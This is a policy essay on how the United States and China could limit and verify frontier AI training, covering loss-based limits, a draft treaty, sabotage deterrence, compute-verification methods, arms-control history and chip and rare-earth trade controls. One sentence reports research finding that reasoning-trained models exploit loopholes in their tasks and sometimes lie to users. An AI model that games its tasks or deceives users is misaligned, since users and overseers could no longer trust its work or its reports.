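The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") lists some of Kaplan's evidence, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of capability:

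| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss without being the most capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the same pattern over a longer period, with the loss of OpenAI's models barely changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025.

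Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change a model's loss without changing what it can do, by adjusting how they train it or how they format the test. Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39 per token. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 per token, although both predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI staff thought this easy to correct. The arithmetic probably is easy, but developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

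The last objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that models trained to reason tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie to users, which is a reason to take his concern seriously.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside companies. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has gone further and proposed legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But Anthropic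 calculates its own capability index, so a Chinese official would have no more reason to trust it than the loss OpenAI reports for its models.

### Would a joint limit be worth its cost?

Supporters argue that no company or country can slow down safely alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want every country to join. OpenAI reported that its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved safety well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,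 reported that employees had asked the American government to help them plan a slowdown.

The strongest objection to a halt is that it would delay benefits. General models already help scientists make discoveries and look for treatments, and the AI exempted by the MIRI draft would not replace all of that work. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues give weight to experts who estimate about a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and at that level even decades of delay could be worth it. A government that put the chance at one in a hundred thousand would reasonably refuse a halt.

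A halt would also freeze the present balance between the two powers, and both could feel cheated. Under a common ceiling, the United States could no longer use its greater computing power to extend its lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their plan. China could no longer catch up by training larger models, and Americans would still be running the strongest existing ones. A movable limit on loss raises a different problem, because it would hold back the leading American companies first while Chinese companies continued to approach the limit.

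Critics also fear that officials would misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think a race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon, because the surveillance would be certain even if the danger it is meant to prevent is speculative.

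Cheating may be the hardest problem, because a site small enough that inspectors might miss it could break the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden site with 1,600 could reach it in about a week if its owners connected the chips efficiently. They think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

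### Deterrence by sabotage

Others argue that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, they would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no government would make the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

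Threatening sabotage is attractive because no state has to trust its rivals to honour a treaty. Governments already spy on one another's technology, and the United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted states to make this arrangement more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

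Critics, including researchers at the RAND think tank, doubt that this would keep the peace. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster around February 2026, but the public did not learn of it until November. A foreign government that was guessing might strike too late, or too early, at a harmless project. Sabotage might also achieve little, since a developer can restart from copies of a model kept elsewhere. A country that expected an attack would have reason to hide its project and hurry. One that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power.

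The MIRI draft still carries some of these dangers because it also depends on the threat to disable data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in known places makes that threat more credible. Under the draft, however, governments would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, and inspectors would give them evidence before they acted. That should make a mistaken attack less likely, though a government facing real sabotage might still fight back.

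### What each side would give up

| Design | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The chance to extend its lead, and secrecy about its data centres | An equal say in the rules, and new frontier models of its own | The chance to catch up with larger models, and secrecy about its data centres and researchers |
| Red lines | Any military or intelligence uses on the list | Little in civilian AI, but member states could lose some military uses | Any military uses on the list, and some surveillance if the list covers it |
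| OpenAI's limits | Its leading companies' freedom to pass the limit | Little at first, because few of its companies are near the frontier | Nothing unless its companies join and reach the limit |
| Deterrence by sabotage | The security of its data centres | The security of its data centres, with less power to threaten others | The security of its data centres |

The EU is outside the Council but would still have influence over a halt, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect countries with that kind of leverage to bargain for a seat.

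Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing wants their treaty now, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures. The incident channel promised in September 2026 could be one such measure. A useful next step would be for American and Chinese specialists to test the same published model and compare results. Neither country would have to give up a model or open a data centre to do this.

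## How rivals could check a limit on AI training

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would let anyone train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without first telling the other government. Satellites could already find an ordinary data centre big enough for such a run, but they could not show what its chips were doing. Neither government could be sure that the other had no hidden site. Inspectors could remove much of that doubt fairly soon if governments let them in. Less intrusive devices that would do the same job need years of development.

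A duty to give notice of training runs is easier to check than a ban, because once a government has announced a run, the other side does not have to examine it. Inspectors can concentrate on chips whose owners say they are using them for other work, and on chips that nobody has declared.

### The size of the run

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. The computing time needed is:

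10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 29,000 chips would need 100 days. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $900 million.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 in a working server uses about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. The run would therefore draw about 29 megawatts (MW) for the servers and 46 MW in total, as much as nearly 39,000 American homes.

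A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. Over two years, the same run would take about 4,000 chips and a little over 6 MW. Parshall calculates that a run of more than about two years would do worse than one started later with better chips and methods, even under a treaty that slowed progress.

### What each method shows, and how ready it is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as a supplement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also covers chip registries and physical inspections, and estimates how long each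 method would take to prepare. Most of the preparation times below come from that paper. The time for counters built into chips is an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and production records | Chips that have gone missing | Who owns how many chips, and where | Under a year for a registry |
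| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 MW | Their location and rough size | In use now |
| Electricity grid data | Large loads that run day and night | How power flows through the country | Utilities already use similar methods |
| Site inspections and cameras | Chips added, removed or altered | The site's layout and equipment | Under a year to start counting, under two for monitored gates |
| Limits on network speed | Whether separate groups of chips could train together | Little about the software | Under a year |
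| Power sensors beside the chips | Work that differs from an approved pattern | Some software, during calibration | Under two years |
| Re-running parts of declared training | False training records | Potentially the whole model, if security fails | One to five years |
| Secure devices beside the chips | Forbidden operations or traffic | Very little, if the device is secure | Two to five years |
| Counters built into new chips | The number of operations performed | Very little, if the chip is secure | 18 months to four years, then about four more to spread |
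| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever the staff disclose | Little |

These time estimates assume strong political support, which does not exist yet. If chip companies began work on built-in counters in 2027, the counters would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. Prices are even harder to estimate reliably, because many of the devices have never been built.

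### What outsiders could see

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test of a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, though there were only four of these. On that evidence, satellites would probably spot the 46 MW site and might miss the 6 MW one.

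These results apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government that disguised a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range.

A rival that can see a data centre still learns little about what it is used for. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW in 2023, and most of them were not used to train frontier models.

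Electricity records could narrow the search. Power companies measure the current leaving a substation and the current reaching customers, and a gap between the two suggests a hidden load. The power company in British Columbia used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each grower drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the company cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

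A hidden data centre that paid for its electricity would be harder to find, because it could share a meter with a factory. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the data centre, or somebody would notice the increase. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to mask a 30 MW data centre, and inspectors could visit them all. Smaller data centres could be hidden in far more places. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding a network of them would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make.

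That would be a large but feasible programme for a government searching its own territory. A rival would have to rely on that government to supply the records or obtain them itself. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to hand over detailed grid data, which would show an enemy where to attack. The method also misses sites that generate their own power.

### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips using ASML's machines, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a registered data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories too, because Huawei has its AI chips made in China.

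Records of new chips do not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out more than thirty of these runs at once. Small companies probably own most of the unaccounted-for chips and use them for ordinary purposes, but some were smuggled, and a government that planned ahead could hold back a stock before joining an accord.

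A registry would still become more effective over time. Old chips wear out and become outdated, so a secret stock is less useful each year if its owner can't add new ones.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips and comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. They would also install cameras and watch the gates so that nobody could swap chips between visits. These steps need no new technology, but they show only that the chips are there.

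Inspectors could learn what the chips have done by accounting for their computing time. The operator lists the work its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the list as they can, and the unverified time must be too short for a secret training run. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors verified 90 percent of them, the remaining 3.65 million would still be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. They would have to verify more than 92 percent at this one site, and the calculation gets harder when a country has many sites.

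Re-running parts of the training is the most thorough way to verify an entry. The developer saves copies of its model throughout training, together with the data and settings. An inspector picks a short stretch, repeats it from one saved copy, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If a tenth of the stretches were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But the developer must supply its most valuable secrets, so the checks have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. The declared number of operations can also differ from the number the chips perform, even when nobody cheats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeat calculations to save memory.

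Inspectors can limit the network between chips instead of examining software. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates that are much larger than a chatbot's answers. If operators divided their chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside, the chips could serve customers but would struggle to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods available soon. However, images and video might not fit through the slow connections, which would hinder permitted work.

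Inspectors could also use sensors to check AI training without reading software. An inspector watches an approved task run, records its pattern of power use and later looks only for departures from that pattern. Ansari reports that a program using power, network and processor data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the operators were cooperating. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training by making it perhaps 20 percent slower, a delay it could easily tolerate. Researchers are still testing the basic measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used sensors on only one model of Nvidia chip, the H200.

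### Guarantees built into the chips

Rivals could also check a limit with counters built into the chips. H100s already contain counters that record operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because the chip's own control software has access to them.

One stronger design adds small security blocks to the chip, each holding an allowance of computing that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until an authority issues a new licence. Ansari calculates that ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, so development time is a bigger obstacle than space.

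Another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, puts a separate security processor beside the AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could count the AI chip's operations, limit which other chips it communicates with, or compare its memory with the declared work. Because the security processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, companies could design one to check a chip's location in perhaps one to two years, and fit it to existing chips in about another year. One that judges what the chip is doing would be harder to develop and take longer.

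These devices could prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. They could also let whoever controls the licences switch off another country's AI, which is a serious objection in both capitals. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. If a rule requires only notice, governments could leave out the off-switch and build a counter that reports when a run passes 10²⁶.

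### What staff could tell

Training a frontier model secretly would take many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could promise whistleblowers rewards and asylum. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. He spent 18 years in prison for it, and staff who report violations of an AI accord could also risk severe punishment.

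Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and ready to use but not certain to work, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten the others. Interviews would probably work better in the United States than in China, because American staff change jobs and talk to journalists. China would then reveal less than it learned, and American negotiators might want more inspections to make up the difference.

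### Secrets, suspicion and military sites

The most useful inspections are also the hardest to accept. Anthropic let the evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR did see that evidence, but it is very hard to imagine Anthropic, or the American government, showing it to Chinese officials.

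Each side also distrusts the other's equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese official would be unlikely to trust an American chip to prove that an American company was following the rules, or to want one used to monitor a Chinese laboratory.

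Military data centres are a further problem. If an accord left them out, a government could move a secret training run to a base, but including them would expose weapons research and intelligence work. A possible compromise is to count and cap the chips that enter a base without inspecting what they do. If the cap were well below 4,000, one base could not complete a prohibited run even in two years, though several bases together might. Under a related arrangement for chemical weapons inspections, a country may cover sensitive equipment and papers before inspectors enter a building.

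### Training in many places, or from a copied model

Training is easiest to check when it happens at a single large site. Developers can also split it among groups of chips in different places, each of which works on its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This often requires little extra computing, according to Parshall. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may need to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. However, each additional site gives inspectors another chance to catch a cheat, and they need to find only one to start uncovering the others.

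Copied and openly released models can escape a limit on individual training runs. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. If one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model has more than 10²⁶ operations behind it, but neither company has exceeded the limit. Negotiators could count all the computation behind a model, wherever it took place. The draft superintelligence treaty addresses the problem with a separate, lower limit on further training. But nobody can inspect every machine that holds a copy, and if a spy steals a finished model, the country that receives it has done no training to detect.

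### Better algorithms shrink the target

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compiles three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in 20 to 27 months. A hundred-day run would then need only 2,900 chips and less than 5 MW. Satellites could not reliably find a run that small, and it would not break the rule.

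Cotra and Denain of METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall seven times as fast, which suggests that the threshold could weaken faster than that. Loss falls when a company uses more computing power as well as when its methods improve, so the figure does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Still, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought efficiency gains were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

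The forum user gw offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden drop may be catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The catching-up explanation seems plausible, but it would not reassure a negotiator much, because a treaty that takes years to amend is as vulnerable to a sudden jump as to a steady trend.

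Small secret projects might gain less from new methods than these averages suggest, because many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up. If they cut it by two-thirds annually, it would reach about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. At 10²⁴, a hundred-day run takes about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt, a power draw typical of a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails before other parts of verification, because inspectors can still monitor known chips individually. They suggest studying whether limits on research, like those in the draft superintelligence treaty, could slow the decline.

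### Overlapping checks and equipment both sides trust

The main answer to these problems is to combine several imperfect methods. Suppose each of six methods has a 30 percent chance of catching a secret training run. If the methods are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, so inspectors would catch the run about 88 percent of the time. A government might well decide not to take that risk with a run costing nearly a billion dollars.

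The weak point in that sum is the assumption that the ways of detecting cheating fail independently. A state that prepares carefully can choose loyal staff, a disguised building and untraced chips together, which lowers the real chance of detection. Baker and colleagues also warn that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. For now, most of the assurance would have to come from inspectors, staff and spies.

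There are more practical ways for rivals to deal with distrust of each other's equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that they agree on an open design and justify every choice in it to each other. If they cannot agree, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors produced the same output. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Each side could also build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the equipment would be affordable if it raised the extra cost from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. For 29,000 chips at 2025 prices, the extra cost would rise from about $45 million to $90 million.

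Random testing would help catch sabotage in the factory. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, inspectors who took apart one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The chance would be only about 10 percent if 100 had been tampered with, but detection would be almost certain with 29,000. Such testing is therefore much better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing the theft of a model, which may require only one compromised device.

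Another approach removes the need to trust a processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the declared work. The two governments could begin by testing such devices on an old model at a site with no secrets, where each could try to fool the other's equipment without risking anything valuable.

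### What nuclear and chemical inspectors could count

Arms control offers some encouragement, because rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections before. It also shows where inspectors tend to fail.

| Agreement | What inspectors could count | How long it took to agree | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | About three years to 1968, and nearly three more for standard inspection rules | Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War |
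| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Missiles, launchers and what left two factories | Six years, from 1981 to 1987 | A banned Russian missile, according to the United States, developed after inspections had ended in 2001 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, chemicals and factories | About twelve years, from 1980 to 1992 | Sarin that Syria kept or made after joining in 2013, and used in 2017 |

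Inspectors did best with objects they could count and watch until they were destroyed. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's factories for 13 years. AI chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, which makes a registry promising. But there are millions of them, and most do lawful work that their owners want to continue. Their lawful uses make them more like uranium enrichment plants, which can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

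The worst failures of nuclear inspection happened outside the declared sites. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and checked the material Iraq had reported, while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same centre. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each country could choose whether to accept it. Western intelligence, not routine inspection, exposed Iran's hidden enrichment plant near Qom in 2009. An AI accord with excellent checks at registered data centres could likewise miss training at unregistered ones.

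A right to demand a surprise inspection may not solve this. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one almost anywhere, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and might face a request in return. Regular visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid singling anyone out.

Slow negotiations are a bigger problem for AI than they were for missiles. If the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 500 in the six years it took to negotiate the INF Treaty. A limit that made sense when talks began would be almost meaningless by the time the parties signed. Negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for updating the limit than to spend years settling on a number.

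Rival governments could also start with what is easiest to check. By 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would need. They then left out underground tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect largely from outside the other's territory. An equivalent agreement on AI would require announcing any training run that uses more than about 10 MW at a single site, backed by a chip registry and a few visits. It would miss smaller runs and those spread across several sites, but it would cover the way companies normally train their largest models, and neither government would have to show the other its software.

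## What chip and rare-earth controls show about trade pressure

An accord that only required governments to announce large training runs would still need a penalty for hiding one. Trade restrictions are the obvious candidate, and the United States and China have used them on each other for years. American controls on AI chips have limited China's computing power without stopping its progress in AI. Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, helped win American concessions within months. Neither government has offered to lift its controls in return for safer AI.

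### Four years of American chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The government gave military reasons for the controls. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

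Chip companies adapted quickly. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap with new performance limits, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them.

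Under President Trump the controls became part of trade bargaining. His administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, agreed to allow them again in July and then asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 it made sales possible for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and sales to China could not exceed half of American sales, but no condition concerned how safely the buyer developed AI.

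Chinese companies could also rent the best chips in data centres abroad. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it became unclear whether that requirement still applied after the Trump administration dropped a wider Biden-era rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that somebody else owned.

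The restrictions of November 2026 address that. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they have three main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporter files reports.
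- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to persuade a foreign factory that an advanced chip falls outside the controls.

The US government also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. That would extend the pressure beyond companies that handle chips to those countries' other exports to the United States.

The rules took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The rules followed a dispute within the US government over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had been slow to restrict the company. ABC News' *Trump administration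 moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Trump suggesting that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. If a president is reluctant to punish a single company during a truce, he would find it even harder to punish the Chinese government for breaking an AI accord.

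### Did the controls hold China back?

The clearest effect of the chip controls is on computing power. The UN scientific panel estimates that China has about 15 percent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers and the United States has 75 percent. One would expect such a gap if the controls worked, but American companies also invest far more, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

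Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts put the figure several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of chip parts from Taiwan's TSMC through an intermediary. Taking chip quality into account, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and about 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines and enough fast memory, and Nvidia's chips keep improving.

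Smuggling weakens the controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could simultaneously carry out nearly five of the hundred-day runs of 10²⁶ operations described earlier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but only some of those chips may have reached China.

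The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in the two countries' computing power. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Several things could explain this. Chinese engineers have become very good at getting more from fewer chips, and American companies publish some of their methods. Chinese companies also used chips that the 2022 rule had failed to cover, and the American government accuses them of copying American laboratories' models.

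The gap might have been smaller without the controls, so some critics are wrong to infer from it that the controls have failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. The evidence suggests that the controls delay Chinese developers and raise their costs, particularly when they want to serve many users or run many experiments. A delay of months would help a country trying to stay ahead, but it would be a weak safeguard against a dangerous model because it would only postpone the model's arrival.

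### China's answer with rare earths

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and computer drives. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It did not ban sales, but officials issued licences slowly.

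The shortage spread within weeks. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford stopped production of its Explorer in Chicago for a week, and several European parts makers shut production lines. The damage far exceeded the value of the trade, because cars that cost tens of thousands of dollars could not leave the factory without parts worth a few dollars.

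The American government responded with its own restrictions, including on chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. H20 sales followed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that the chips were part of the deal on magnets. The administration had thus traded away a control it had justified on security grounds three months earlier.

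A second round that autumn followed the same course. On 29 September, BIS extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any business at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China would individually review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. The two presidents met in South Korea three weeks later, and both sides suspended their new rules.

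| When | American concessions | Chinese concessions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cut new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent | Cut new tariffs on American goods from 125 to 10 percent |
| June–July 2025 | Lifted limits on chip-design software and agreed to allow H20 sales | Approved more rare-earth licences |
| November 2025 | Suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff | Suspended the October rare-earth rules for a year |
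| January 2026 | Allowed applications to sell H200s | None announced in exchange |
| By November 2026 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027 |

These concessions are temporary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the ownership rule to return after 9 November 2026 unless the US government extended the suspension. China likewise kept its April licensing system and only applied it less strictly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed on a framework for tariff cuts worth US$30 billion, but their disputes over chips remain.

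Both governments therefore gave way under pressure, but only on measures they had recently introduced. China kept its AI programme, and the United States kept its controls on the best chips. Each also began to reduce its dependence on the other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and promised a minimum price for its output. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20 almost as soon as Washington allowed its sale. A threat to cut off supplies loses force as the other side finds substitutes, so a government that uses it in ordinary trade disputes may have little leverage left when it needs to enforce an accord.

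### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

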